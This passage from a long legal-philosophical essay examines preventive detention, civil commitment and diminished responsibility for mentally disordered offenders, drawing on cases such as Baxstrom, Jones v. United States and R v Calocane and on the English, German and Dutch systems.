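In 1973 a court in Albany County, New York, released John Richards, who had spent about three years in hospital after being charged with stabbing two strangers. The witnesses had disappeared, and he had pleaded guilty to a weapons charge. Within a month police arrested him for stabbing another man to death. A local newspaper listed his case with three others and concluded that people who could not recognise dangerous patients should not decide whom to release.

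A patient who is locked up but would have harmed nobody can't prove it, because he can't show what he would have done at liberty. If he behaves well on the ward, staff may attribute that to the ward. Steadman argues that this is why psychiatrists' habit of predicting too much violence goes unnoticed. Newspapers can report violence by a released patient but can't identify a needless detention, so an official who wants to avoid blame has a motive to detain in doubtful cases.

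Supervision after release hides errors too. Suppose an assessor classes a man as high risk, a nurse visits him every week and he hurts no one. Either the assessor was wrong or the visits worked, and we can't tell which from his record alone. A later crime doesn't always show that the forecast was right either. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* discusses the argument that people whom the authorities treat as high risk may come to see themselves that way and become more likely to offend.

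Occasionally a court forces a large release, and researchers can see what the detained people do afterwards. New York kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that the procedure for keeping him there denied him the equal protection of the law. New York then had to move nearly a thousand other patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and the state had considered them among its most dangerous patients.

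Steadman and Cocozza followed 967 patients who were moved from secure to ordinary hospitals after the ruling in *Baxstrom v. Herold*. Over four and a half years, 20 per cent assaulted someone, counting assaults that caused no injury, and only 24 patients went back to secure hospitals. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that by the end of the first year doctors had certified seven as too dangerous for an ordinary hospital, and more than 200 had been released.

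This is strong evidence that most of these patients had not needed maximum security, but weaker evidence that they could all have lived safely at home. According to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), about half were still in ordinary hospitals after four years, 27 per cent were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. Many were middle-aged or older, so younger men might have behaved differently. Follow-ups of people released from German preventive detention provide a more recent comparison.

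Steadman and Cocozza also studied 98 patients who had returned to the community, 14 of whom became violent. Of the 36 who were under 50 and had more serious criminal records, 11 became violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Age and criminal record were therefore useful predictors. But detaining all 36 would have produced 28 errors, because 25 of them were not violent and 3 violent patients would have been missed. Predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced only 14. Few people would choose a policy by its total number of errors, because an assault and a mistaken detention are different kinds of error and counting them equally is itself a moral judgement.

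### How many mistakes are acceptable

Better tools could reduce the number of mistaken detentions, but they cannot settle how many the state should accept. In the example with a 10 per cent base rate, officials detain 270 harmless people to stop 70 dangerous ones. Whether that is defensible depends on the severity of the expected harm, which could be a punch or a killing, and on the length of detention, which could be a week or twenty years. Fazel and colleagues call the balance primarily a political matter. The same tool may be accurate enough for deciding who gets weekly visits but far too inaccurate for deciding who stays locked up.

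The law can also decide who bears more of the risk of error without estimating how dangerous an offender is. English judges at first had to presume that some offenders were dangerous when considering imprisonment for public protection, an indeterminate sentence introduced in 2005. This presumption put more of the risk on the offender.

Steadman noticed that Americans say it is better to let many guilty people go in criminal trials than to imprison one innocent person, but they support detaining far more mentally ill people than would ever be violent. This difference in standards needs a justification, since a harmless patient in a locked ward loses his liberty just as a harmless prisoner does. Steadman's evidence suggests that greater accuracy doesn't justify it, because the psychiatrists in his study could not tell which of their patients were dangerous.

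Treatment is a better reason. A patient may recover in hospital, so even a mistaken commitment may do him some good, though only if he needs treatment and the hospital provides it. One can also argue that a responsible person can decide against a crime, and that the state should leave him the chance to do so. This makes it harder to justify detaining him, but people accept some mistaken confinement of responsible adults. Health authorities sometimes quarantine everyone from an area with an outbreak, including people who have had no close contact with the disease and probably don't have it. But quarantine usually ends within weeks, while detention for a risk of crime may last for years.

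Corrado's punishment principle rules out any such trade for the robber in case B, so even a perfect risk tool would not change his case. Anyone who rejects the principle must decide how many harmless people the state may hold to stop one robber like him, and whether the same limit should apply to patients like the man in case A.

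## Committing a dangerous person who is not responsible

The man in case A was not responsible for attacking his neighbour, so the state may not punish him, but it may be able to keep him in a psychiatric hospital. American law has two main ways to do this. In ordinary civil commitment, a relative, a doctor or an official asks a court to detain him, and nobody has to prove a crime. After an insanity verdict, a criminal court has already found that he committed the act because of a mental disorder, and in some places that verdict alone is enough to send him to hospital.

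The route to commitment affects who has to prove what. The table gives the rules in force in the District of Columbia when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Jones v. United States* (1983).

| | Ordinary civil commitment | After an insanity verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof needed to commit him** | The government must prove that he is mentally ill and likely to injure himself or others | He has already proved at his trial that he was insane, and commitment follows automatically |
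| **Standard of proof** | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not |
| **Jury** | At the commitment hearing, if he wants one | Only at the criminal trial |
| **First hearing on release** | After 90 days, if he asks | Within 50 days |
| **Later hearings** | Every six months, if he asks | Every six months, if he asks |
| **Proof needed for release** | He must prove that he is no longer ill or no longer dangerous | The same |
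| **Can the hospital release him on its own?** | Yes | No, the court must approve |

Many states treated the two groups more alike. According to a survey cited in the judgment, nineteen states used their ordinary civil commitment procedure after an insanity verdict, and fourteen jurisdictions automatically committed at least some defendants who received that verdict.

A few defendants reach hospital without a verdict because they are unfit to stand trial. Indiana charged Theon Jackson, a deaf man of 27 who could not read or write, with two robberies, one of four dollars and one of five, according to the University of Virginia's *Jackson v. Indiana 406 U.S. 715 (1972)*. He could not understand the charges, and no treatment was likely to change that, so holding him until he became fit could have meant holding him for life. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could hold him as unfit only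 long enough to find out whether he would become fit. After that, the state had to begin ordinary civil commitment or release him. The Court also held that the nature and length of a commitment must bear a reasonable relation to its purpose, a general rule that later cases rely on.

### Grounds, evidence and proof

A diagnosis alone is not enough to commit someone. In 1957 a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson, whose father thought he had delusions, to a state hospital, where he stayed for nearly 15 years. Donaldson had never been dangerous to anyone, and he had supported himself for about 14 years before he was committed. A halfway house offered to take him, and a college friend offered four times, but the superintendent refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state may not simply keep someone in custody if he is not dangerous and can live safely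 outside, alone or with help from people willing to give it.

"Dangerous" can still be a broad term. Michael Jones, the defendant in the 1983 case, had tried to steal a jacket from a department store. The Court refused to limit danger to violence, and noted that thefts sometimes turn violent when the thief tries to escape. That is true, but the likely harm is the loss of a jacket, which is very small compared with indefinite detention.

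European law puts more emphasis on medical evidence. A Dutch court had renewed Frits Winterwerp's detention every year on reports from the doctor who was treating him, and no judge ever heard him. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for non-emergency detention of someone for a mental disorder. Objective medical evidence must show a genuine disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to require compulsory confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but the Netherlands had still violated his rights because he had no proper opportunity to challenge the detention before a court.

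*Addington v. Texas* (1979) is the leading U.S. case on the standard of proof for commitment. Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for six years when police arrested him for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him. He admitted he was ill and disputed only the testimony of two psychiatrists that he was probably dangerous. The Supreme Court decided that "more likely than not" was too weak a standard, because a patient has more to lose from a mistake than the state has. It also refused to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the justices doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove danger so firmly and expected doctors, relatives and later reviews to correct mistaken commitments. The Court instead required clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate standard.

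A later article, *Clear but Unconvincing*, argues that the Court should have chosen the criminal standard. The justices' confidence that mistakes would be corrected later is hard to share after Donaldson's case, since he asked for release again and again. Their worry about proof is more serious, because a standard that nobody could meet would keep some very ill people out of hospital. But if danger is that hard to prove, courts will commit more people by mistake.

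A higher standard of proof wouldn't settle how likely the harm has to be. A court can be certain that a man has a 10 per cent chance of seriously assaulting someone within a year. The legislature should decide whether that chance is high enough to call him "dangerous".

### The ward and the treatment

The place of confinement has to suit its purpose. Belgium kept a man in the psychiatric wing of a prison for seven months while he waited for a place in a proper institution. In *Aerts v Belgium* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the wing was not a suitable place to detain people with mental disorders.

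American law is less clear about whether a patient has a right to treatment. Donaldson's hospital called his care "milieu therapy", which staff conceded was a euphemism for living in the hospital. He spent long periods in a room with 60 patients. The Supreme Court decided his case on the narrower ground that he was harmless, and left open whether the state must treat dangerous patients. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Burger pointed out that some illnesses have no effective treatment and that Donaldson had refused some of what the hospital offered. Neither point excuses the hospital for denying his requests for occupational training and a chance to discuss his case.

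### Release

After an insanity verdict, the state may hold someone only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Terry Foucha's doctors found him sane but would not certify that he was safe. Louisiana argued that he had an antisocial personality and had been in several fights at the hospital. The Court ruled for Foucha and said that Louisiana could prosecute him for the fights. Many convicts have similar personalities, and the state releases them when their sentences end.

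The ruling may be narrower than it looks. *Fourteenth Amendment Continued Confinement Insanity Acquittees* finds two conflicting grounds in it, that a sane man must go free and that Louisiana's law was too broad. Justice O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the majority, took the narrower view. She thought a state might be able to detain a sane but dangerous person after an insanity verdict if it carefully limited the detention, but that it could not hold him as a mental patient without a medical reason.

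### Confinement longer than a prison sentence

A conviction for attempting to steal the jacket carried a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Jones had already been in hospital for longer than that when he asked the court either to release him or to make the government justify his detention in an ordinary civil commitment hearing. At his first hearing, a hospital psychologist had testified that he was still dangerous, and Jones's lawyer had presented no evidence.

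The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the maximum sentence was irrelevant to how long Jones could be held. A sentence reflects aims such as retribution and deterrence, but Jones had not been convicted, so the state could not punish him. It was holding him because he was ill and dangerous, and no one could predict how long he would take to recover.

This reasoning can also help a patient. Under the District's law, a patient who had killed someone could leave within 50 days of the verdict if he had recovered, while a convicted killer would serve years. But the same reasoning allows a patient who stole something to be held longer than the maximum sentence for a convicted thief. Van Wiltenburg (2018), in *Theories of Personhood*, describes the same contrast in Canadian law between a prison sentence and detention after a finding of "not criminally responsible".

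Jones accepted that the verdict alone could justify holding him for as long as a convicted thief, which was a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the government could hold him longer only if it proved its case by clear and convincing evidence, as it would have to for anyone else. The majority objected that a new hearing would repeat much of the criminal trial. But the hearing would mainly concern Jones's condition at that time, and evidence about the jacket would matter much less.

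Brennan's rule would probably have reduced public safety very little. When a lower court's ruling briefly freed Jones, he was back in hospital within two weeks on an emergency civil commitment, for conduct unrelated to the theft. If the government had strong enough evidence to commit him, it had little reason to avoid a hearing. Even so, the Supreme Court found only one state, Connecticut, that required release once the maximum sentence for the offense would have ended.

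There were other cases like Jones's. Donaldson was confined for almost 15 years without being accused of any crime, and the *Baxstrom* patients in New York had been confined for nearly as long on average. These cases became famous because the confinement was extreme, so they are not a guide to how long a typical patient stays. But they show how long a patient can be held when no sentence sets an end date and he has to prove that he is safe.

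### Hospital orders in England and Wales

In England and Wales, ordinary civil detention usually begins without a court order. Two doctors recommend it, a specially trained professional (often a social worker) applies to the hospital, and the patient can then ask a tribunal to discharge him.

A criminal court can make a hospital order instead of imposing a prison sentence. Two doctors must give evidence that the offender has a mental disorder that makes hospital treatment appropriate, and the court must think that hospital is the most suitable way to deal with him. The court can also make a hospital order after an insanity verdict, when its other options are supervision in the community and an absolute discharge, but most people on hospital orders have been convicted. The court need not find that the disorder caused the crime or that the offender was not responsible for it, so the order does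 not fit neatly into Corrado's two categories. A court cannot make a hospital order after a murder conviction, which carries a mandatory life sentence.

Under an ordinary hospital order, the patient's psychiatrist can discharge him. If the Crown Court thinks the public needs protection from serious harm, it can add a restriction order, which has no time limit. The psychiatrist then needs the Justice Secretary's consent to discharge him, move him or give him leave. A tribunal can also discharge him, often on conditions, and the Justice Secretary can recall him to hospital.

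The Mental Health Act 2025 amends this system but has not yet changed most of it. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, the sections that came into force on 18 February 2026 widened the group of detained people whom the government can transfer to hospital. They also allow conditions that deprive a restricted patient of his liberty in the community, if he would otherwise pose a risk of serious harm to others. The UK Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that the old law gave no power to impose such conditions. The change could let some patients leave hospital sooner, but they may now be discharged to a place they aren't free to leave.

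In April 2026 two more sections took effect, one of which brought certain private care providers under the Human Rights Act, as the law firm Hempsons explains in *Additional sections of the Mental Health Act 2025 are now in force*. By July 2026 the government had set no dates for the other main changes, which include stricter grounds for civil detention and a 28-day limit for moving prisoners to hospital, so the older grounds for detention still apply for now. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, Rethink Mental Illness expects the main reforms to begin in 2027 at the earliest and to take ten years.

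### Why confinement might be fair

Corrado's detention principle permits the state to confine people who are not responsible, but it doesn't explain why this is fair to them. The usual justification has three steps:

1. Detaining a responsible person takes away his chance to decide against a crime. If a disorder has destroyed someone's ability to guide his conduct by reasons, he has no such decision to lose.
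2. He could not fairly be blamed for the harm, so the state may not use punishment to protect others from him.
3. He loses his liberty for other people's safety through no fault of his own, so the state owes him care in return.

According to Van Wiltenburg, the philosopher Alan Brudner thinks that real autonomy means acting on ends a person has set for himself, and that the state may override a dangerous person's choices when his ability to act this way is drastically impaired.

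This argument justifies less than commitment usually involves. The man's delusion in case A governs how he acts toward his neighbour, but he may still be able to decide what to read, whom to see and how to spend his money. A locked ward restricts all these choices. The argument therefore supports detaining him only while the delusion makes him dangerous, and it gives the hospital a reason to leave him as many other decisions as it safely can.

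The philosopher Herbert Morris objects that treating patients means regarding what they do as mere happenings, whereas punishing offenders at least means regarding them as people who made a choice. Van Wiltenburg adds that the law can come to reduce the patient to his illness and make him ashamed of what he is. Staff should take this seriously, but a doctor can regard the attack as a symptom without regarding everything else the man says and does as one. He would also gain little respect from being imprisoned for something he could not fairly be blamed for.

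Step 2 is sound, but it only rules out punishment. It doesn't show that detention is justified. In Jones's case, the Court used Step 2 as part of its reason for ignoring the maximum sentence.

The state owes care to the people it commits, but an offer of treatment can't justify detention by itself. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, a lower court had suggested that the state owes treatment in return for committing people without some of the protections of a criminal trial. Chief Justice Burger replied that, on one reading, this would let the state confine anyone it was willing to treat, even someone who could manage well outside. Care is better seen as a further duty that arises once the state has a good reason to detain someone. If an illness can't be cured, the state still owes the patient decent conditions and an honest effort to reduce the risk he poses.

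### The objection from disability discrimination

Mental disorder alone predicts little violence. Most people with a severe disorder never seriously hurt anyone, and much of the extra risk is among those who also misuse alcohol or drugs. Nobody proposes to commit young men, even though, as the legal scholar Elyn Saks (quoted by Van Wiltenburg) points out, they are much more likely to be violent than people with symptoms of mental illness.

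The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom has ratified and the United States has not, forbids states to use disability to justify detaining someone. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty applies this even when the state detains someone for a disability combined with danger. If two men are equally likely to assault someone, and the state may detain only the one with schizophrenia, then in the committee's view he is detained because of his disability.

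Both men in the example are dangerous, so the law's requirement of danger as well as disorder does not justify treating them differently. A better justification is that the man with schizophrenia may have lost an ability that the other man still has. If he cannot recognise that his beliefs are false, a warning or the threat of prison may not deter him. This would justify treating him differently, but not a patient with schizophrenia who can guide his conduct.

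Most commitment laws apply to people who are mentally ill and dangerous, whether or not they have lost the capacity that makes blame fair. The discrimination objection is therefore stronger against the laws as written than against the theory behind them.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler and the lawyer John Dawson have proposed a law that doesn't mention mental disorder. Doctors could treat any patient against his will, whether his illness was physical or mental, if he lacked the capacity to decide and the treatment was in his interests. The UN committee rejects tests of capacity too, partly because officials mostly apply them to disabled people. That is a good reason to watch how officials use such a test, but a state that could never act on lost capacity would have to let a delirious patient wander into traffic or stop him under another name.

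A law based on the patient's own interests doesn't settle what to do about danger to others. Szmukler argues that if risk alone is enough to justify detention, it should be enough for everyone, with or without a disorder. The state could follow this by also detaining the robber in case B, or by ending detention for danger. The first option would violate the punishment principle, and the second would free the man in case A while he still believed that his neighbour was gassing him. A rule that required both danger and a loss of capacity from any cause would avoid both results. It would also remove the explicit reference to disability, although most of the people it affected would still be disabled.

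### Case A from admission to discharge

Suppose the man in case A lives somewhere with rules like those in the District of Columbia table. After the attack, the police take him to a hospital, which can hold him briefly as an emergency. If he is too ill to stand trial, the hospital may treat him for as long as it reasonably needs to find out whether he can become fit. He improves on medication, and the court finds him not guilty by reason of insanity.

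He goes straight back to hospital, and a judge hears his case within 50 days. If he still believes in the gas, the judge should keep him there even if he has behaved well, because good behaviour on a ward away from his neighbour doesn't show that he would be safe near the neighbour. The hospital should treat him, check regularly whether he still has the delusion, and hold him under no more security than he needs.

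Suppose that after eight months medication controls his illness and the delusion has gone. His doctors estimate that he has a 2 per cent chance of seriously assaulting someone within a year if he lives away from the neighbour, takes his medication and sees a nurse every week. The court should release him on those conditions, because he has regained the capacity whose loss justified holding him, and supervision restricts him much less than a ward does. If the hospital wanted to keep him beyond the longest sentence he could have received for the assault, it should have to prove its case again, as Brennan proposed.

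In England, a restriction order would be more likely if he had seriously injured the neighbour. Under that order, the Justice Secretary or a tribunal would decide whether to release him, not his psychiatrist alone.

If he later misses two appointments, the nurse should visit him and a doctor should examine him. Missed appointments are a reason to check whether the delusion has returned, but they don't prove that it has. If he is well and missed them because he dislikes the nurse, the clinic should find him another one.

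## Dealing with offenders whose responsibility is reduced

Nobody could fairly blame the man in case A for attacking his neighbour. Many other offenders are harder to classify, because a mental disorder weakened their understanding or self-control without destroying it. They deserve some punishment, but less than an offender with ordinary self-control would deserve for the same act. If their sentences depend only on what they deserve, they will leave prison sooner. Yet poor self-control, which is a reason to punish them less, may also make them more likely to hurt someone again.

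### Diminished responsibility in England and Wales

Britain deals with these offenders mainly through a partial defence called diminished responsibility, which comes from Scotland. In 1867 Alexander Dingwall stood trial there for murdering his wife. The judge, Lord Deas, told the jurors they could allow for Dingwall's weakness of mind by convicting him of culpable homicide, the Scottish counterpart of manslaughter. Murder carried a mandatory death sentence, so the lesser verdict saved him from hanging. Parliament adopted the defence for England and Wales in the Homicide Act 1957.

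The defence still applies only to murder, which now carries a mandatory life sentence. According to the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), this is because a judge can allow for reduced culpability in any other crime by passing a lighter sentence.

Patrick Byrne strangled a young woman in a Birmingham hostel and mutilated her body. Doctors testified that he had violent sexual urges which he found very difficult, perhaps impossible, to resist. The jury convicted him of murder after the judge told them, in effect, that this was not enough for the defence of diminished responsibility. In *R v Byrne* (1960), the Court of Criminal Appeal held that the defence covered weak control as well as poor understanding, and changed the conviction to manslaughter. English law takes account of weak control in this defence, although it ignores it in the insanity test.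 But the court left Byrne's life sentence in place because of the danger he posed, so his reduced responsibility did not shorten his sentence.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 replaced the vague wording of 1957 with four requirements. The defendant must show that each is more likely than not to be true:

1. He had an abnormality of mental functioning when he killed.
2. It arose from a recognised medical condition.
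3. It substantially impaired his ability to understand his conduct, form a rational judgement or control himself.
4. It explains the killing, which means that it caused him to kill or contributed significantly.

The second requirement excludes people who had a sympathetic motive but no disorder. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) describes an earlier complaint that this requirement would make the defence harder to use for people who kill a suffering relative out of compassion. The Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had answered in 2006 that the defence should not become a "backdoor route" for rational mercy killers. That answer fits the idea behind the defence, because a carer who reasons clearly has lost none of the abilities in the third requirement.

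The Act does not define "substantially". In *R v Golds* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an impairment must be weighty, not just more than trivial. The jury decides whether an impairment is weighty enough, and no medical test can establish where that threshold lies.

### Prison, hospital or both

After the conviction, the judge decides how much responsibility the offender retained. The Sentencing Council's *Manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility* gives these figures for a single killing:

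| Responsibility retained | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24 years | 15 to 40 years |
| Medium | 15 years | 10 to 25 years |
| Lower | 7 years | 3 to 12 years |

The Sentencing Council's *Manslaughter Annex D* (2018), a draft of the guideline, states that everyone convicted on this basis had a substantial impairment, so even an offender in the top row, "high", was less responsible than an ordinary murderer. The full sentencing range is 3 to 40 years, while none of the ranges that *Reflections on the Manslaughter Sentencing Guidelines* lists for other kinds of manslaughter goes above 24.

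The judge uses the medical evidence to choose a row in the guideline's table, and also considers whether the offender made his disorder worse, for example by taking drugs. The Sentencing Council's *Manslaughter* (2018) reports that the Council, while preparing the guideline, asked the psychiatrist Adrian Grounds how far psychiatric evidence can settle the degree of responsibility retained. Psychiatrists can describe an offender's symptoms and how they affected his decisions, but they have no special expertise in how much blame remains, so the judge has to decide that.

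The judge must also decide where to send the offender. A hospital order contains no punishment, while a hybrid order is a prison sentence that the offender begins in hospital. If he recovers early under a hybrid order, the Justice Secretary will generally send him to prison to serve the rest. A patient who recovers under a hospital order instead returns to the community, usually on conditions if he is under restrictions.

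The Court of Appeal's *R v Calocane* (2024) reviews the main rulings on this choice. *R v Vowles* (2015) required judges to weigh the offender's need for treatment, how far the disorder accounts for the crime, how much punishment he should receive, and which arrangement would best protect the public, including after his release. A judge need not order hospital just because two psychiatrists recommend it. Some lawyers took *Vowles* to make prison the default. *R v Edwards* (2018) rejected that reading, but still required judges to consider a hybrid order before a hospital order and to have "sound reasons" for passing a sentence without punishment, which is close to a presumption in favour of punishment. One sound reason is that the crime was very largely due to the illness.

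*R v Nelson* (2020) added that a hybrid order is particularly suitable when the offender deserves some punishment despite his disorder, or when he may refuse treatment, leaving the hospital with a dangerous man it could not treat.

Appeal judges sometimes overturn hospital orders. Crimeline's *Hospital Orders* describes a 2025 case in which a man convicted of rape had received a hospital order without restrictions. The Court of Appeal found this unduly lenient, said the judge had sentenced him on a false basis, and replaced the order with five years in custody followed by three years on extended licence.

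### The Calocane case

Early on 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane stabbed three people to death in Nottingham: Barnaby Webber and Grace O'Malley-Kumar, both 19-year-old students, and Ian Coates, a 65-year-old school caretaker. He then drove Coates's van into three pedestrians. Calocane had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that voices were controlling him and would harm his family if he disobeyed.

He denied murder but admitted manslaughter and three attempted murders. The psychiatrists' evidence matched the four requirements almost exactly. He had a recognised condition, schizophrenia, which had produced a psychosis. The psychosis had substantially impaired his judgement and self-control, and he would not have attacked anyone without it. One psychiatrist thought he had not even understood the nature of his conduct, but the others disagreed. The bereaved families were concerned, so the prosecution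 asked another psychiatrist to review the reports before accepting the pleas.

Diminished responsibility is not a defence to attempted murder, so the same illness reduced three of his crimes from murder to manslaughter but left the other three as attempted murder. The defence doesn't extend to attempted murder because that offence carries no mandatory life sentence to avoid. This is a sound legal reason, but it means the verdicts are a poor guide to how responsible he was.

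In January 2024 the judge put Calocane's retained responsibility at the lower end. He first worked out the prison sentence he might have passed. The starting point for one killing was seven years, but with three deaths and three attempted murders he thought a life sentence would be right, with a minimum term of 30 years before reductions. He took off a third for the guilty pleas, leaving 20 years. He then took off a third of the remainder to match the point at which a prisoner serving a fixed sentence could seek parole, leaving 13 years and 4 months. He made a hospital order with restrictions instead of passing that sentence.

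The Solicitor General, a government law officer, asked the Court of Appeal to replace this with a life sentence and a hybrid order, arguing that Calocane had kept some responsibility and that planning the attacks and buying knives made the attacks more serious. In May 2024 the court refused, accepting the evidence that the planning was part of a single psychotic episode. Calocane had also stopped taking his medication, but the psychiatrist Nigel Blackwood regarded this as a result of the illness, because Calocane did not believe he was ill. Calocane's history supports Blackwood's view, since in 2021 he had told staff that he had never been unwell and that mental health services had created the voices.

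The judges also thought a hospital order would protect the public better. Under a hybrid order, Calocane might recover enough to go to prison, where nobody could force him to take medication. The Parole Board would later decide on his release, and a probation officer would supervise him. Under the hospital order, a mental health team would watch for signs of relapse and could return him to hospital quickly. The judges expected him to spend the rest of his life in a secure hospital under either order.

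This reasoning about safety is persuasive, and it shows that less punishment need not mean less protection when the danger comes from a treatable illness. The refusal to punish is easier to dispute. Blackwood attributed the attacks entirely to the illness, but he also said that Calocane retained some responsibility because he was not legally insane. If so, Calocane presumably deserved some punishment. But what an offender deserves is an upper limit on punishment, so a court can impose less without wronging him, and here the extra punishment would have made a relapse more likely. The victims' families may still reasonably feel that the court treated them unjustly.

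After a public inquiry finished hearing 164 witnesses, Emma Webber, Barnaby's mother, called the outcome a miscarriage of justice (Bennett, *'Valdo Calocane got away with murder'*). The inquiry expects to publish its findings in spring 2027, so it has not yet said whether anyone mishandled the case. At its opening, its lawyer said that it would examine the facts behind the psychiatric evidence and whether everything now known was known at the time (The Independent, *Families at centre of Nottingham attacks will have concerns examined*). It is also looking at toxicology. The Court of Appeal noted that there was no evidence of substance abuse, but Calocane had declined to give samples after his arrest, so the lack of evidence is less informative. New facts could change the estimate of his retained responsibility, but they are unlikely to overturn a diagnosis that doctors first made in 2020.

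Much of the inquiry concerns the years before the killings. The Independent's *Mother of Nottingham killer Valdo Calocane asked for son to be admitted* reports that in May 2020 a team chose to treat Calocane at home after he tried to break into a neighbour's flat. Soon after his release he tried to get into another flat, and a woman was so frightened that she jumped from a first-floor window and seriously injured her spine. His mother then asked for him to be admitted to hospital, and the next day doctors recommended detaining him. Services later recorded "no incidents of violence" before discharging him. Effective treatment might have prevented the killings, and then nobody would have had to decide how to punish him.

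In June 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed that someone who intended to kill, but had a partial defence, should be guilty of "murder with a partial defence" and not manslaughter. The final label might be "murder with diminished responsibility". This would answer the complaint that "manslaughter" hides the killer's intention. The maximum sentence would remain life and judges could still pass a lower one, so presumably they could also make a hospital order. Calocane's crimes would therefore have had a different name under the proposal, but he would probably still have been sent to hospital.

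The Commission would create a separate offence of second-degree murder for people who meant to cause serious injury but not death, and they would have no partial defence. Oddly, if two men had the same disorder, the verdict would then mention it for the one who meant to kill but not for the one who meant only to injure. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* says that its consultation on these proposals closed on 30 September 2026. A paper on the defences themselves should follow in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028.

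### Three other designs

Germany recognises reduced responsibility for every crime. Under section 21 of the German Criminal Code, a judge may reduce the sentence if one of the conditions listed in the insanity rule substantially diminished the offender's ability to understand that his act was unlawful or to act on that understanding. For murder, which normally carries life imprisonment, the reduced range is 3 to 15 years. If the condition also makes him likely to commit further serious offences, the court must send him to a psychiatric hospital as well. He normally goes there first, and his time there counts towards his prison sentence, up to a limit of two-thirds. A man with a nine-year sentence who spends six years in hospital has three left, and a court can suspend those. The hospital can hold him beyond the nine years if he remains dangerous, and a court regularly reviews his detention.

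The Dutch system also combines punishment with treatment. A court can sentence a partly responsible offender to prison and add *terbeschikkingstelling*, or TBS, which in its strictest form is compulsory treatment in a secure clinic. The crime must be fairly serious, the offender must have had a disorder at the time, and the order must be necessary to protect others. He usually serves the prison sentence first. TBS then lasts two years, and a court can extend it by one or two years at a time, with no overall limit if the crime was violent. Dutch judges often give a partly responsible offender a shorter prison sentence, but the law does not require them to reduce it in proportion to his responsibility.

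Combining a prison sentence with commitment, as the Dutch TBS order allows, has the advantage of dealing with desert and danger separately. But it can treat a partly responsible offender worse than anyone else. A fully responsible offender is released when his sentence ends, and a non-responsible patient can be released when it is safe. A partly responsible offender must finish his sentence and also be safe to release. Counting hospital time towards the sentence, as Germany does, removes much of this unfairness. TBS also gives defendants a reason to refuse psychiatric assessment, because a court may find it harder to impose the order without a clear diagnosis.

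The American verdict "guilty but mentally ill" offers much less. Michigan introduced it in 1975, after a court ruling led to the release of people acquitted as insane, some of whom then committed violent crimes. Delaware's version, which Corrado quotes, applies if a psychiatric disorder substantially disturbed the defendant's thinking, feeling or behaviour, or left him without enough willpower to choose whether to act. The judge can usually pass any sentence available for the crime. In *State v. Wilson* (1992), the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld a death sentence for a man who had pleaded guilty but mentally ill to killing two girls at their school.

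Corrado adds that some of these states provide for imprisonment followed by indefinite detention. The offender can then receive both the full punishment of a responsible person and the indefinite confinement of a non-responsible one. The verdict may lead to a psychiatric assessment in prison, but a state can assess prisoners without a special verdict. Jurors may also choose it over an insanity acquittal because they mistakenly think it will reduce the sentence.

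### Morse's single verdict

In 1984 Morse opposed partial excuses, arguing that even people with serious mental problems usually find it easy enough to obey the law. By 2003, in *Diminished Rationality, Diminished Responsibility*, he had changed his mind and proposed a new verdict for all crimes, "guilty but partially responsible". A jury would return it if the defendant's rationality was substantially diminished at the time of the crime and this affected his conduct. The legislature would set the reduction in punishment in advance, so neither the jury nor the judge would have to calculate how responsible he was.

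| Design | Crimes covered | Effect on punishment | Further confinement for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminished responsibility, England and Wales | Murder | Manslaughter, with any sentence up to life | Hospital order, or a life sentence with or without a hybrid order |
| Section 21, Germany | All | Judge may reduce it | Psychiatric hospital |
| Prison and TBS, Netherlands | Fairly serious crimes | Often a shorter prison sentence | Secure clinic, renewed by a court |
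| Guilty but mentally ill, United States | Most or all, depending on the state | Often none | Indefinite detention in some states |
| Morse's proposal | All | Fixed reduction | None, unless he qualifies for civil commitment |

Suppose every partly responsible offender gets the same one-third reduction, and a robbery would otherwise deserve nine years. A robber who only just qualifies gets six years, and so does one who was much less responsible and came close to a full insanity defence. A robber who narrowly fails to qualify gets nine.

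Responsibility has no unit of measurement, so critics object that any such line is arbitrary. But without a middle verdict, courts must still draw a line between full punishment and acquittal, and putting someone on the wrong side of that line is a bigger mistake. In the example, the robber would serve three years too many if a jury wrongly denied him the middle verdict, but nine if it wrongly rejected an insanity defence, though an acquittal might also lead to a long commitment. More verdicts do mean more borderline cases, which is a good reason to have only one middle verdict.

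The objection about danger is harder to answer. The robber would leave prison three years earlier, perhaps with the same disorder that contributed to the crime. Treatment in prison might make him less dangerous, and the state could commit him if he became non-responsible. But if he remained dangerous and partly responsible, Morse's own principles would leave him close to the gap between punishment and commitment. Keeping him in prison for the full nine years would punish him more than he deserves. If the state detains him beyond his deserved sentence, it should openly justify doing so on grounds of safety, as the Germans and Dutch try to do.

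Morse's wording also creates a difficulty for people with weak self-control. Because Morse rejects lack of control as a separate excuse, the killer in case C would qualify for a reduction only if his disorder had also affected his rationality. The killer knows what he is doing, so he might get no reduction.

### Case C in England and the Netherlands

The man in case C knew what he was doing when he killed, but his disorder had left him with much less self-control than most people. Suppose doctors agree that the disorder contributed significantly to the killing and that hospital treatment would help.

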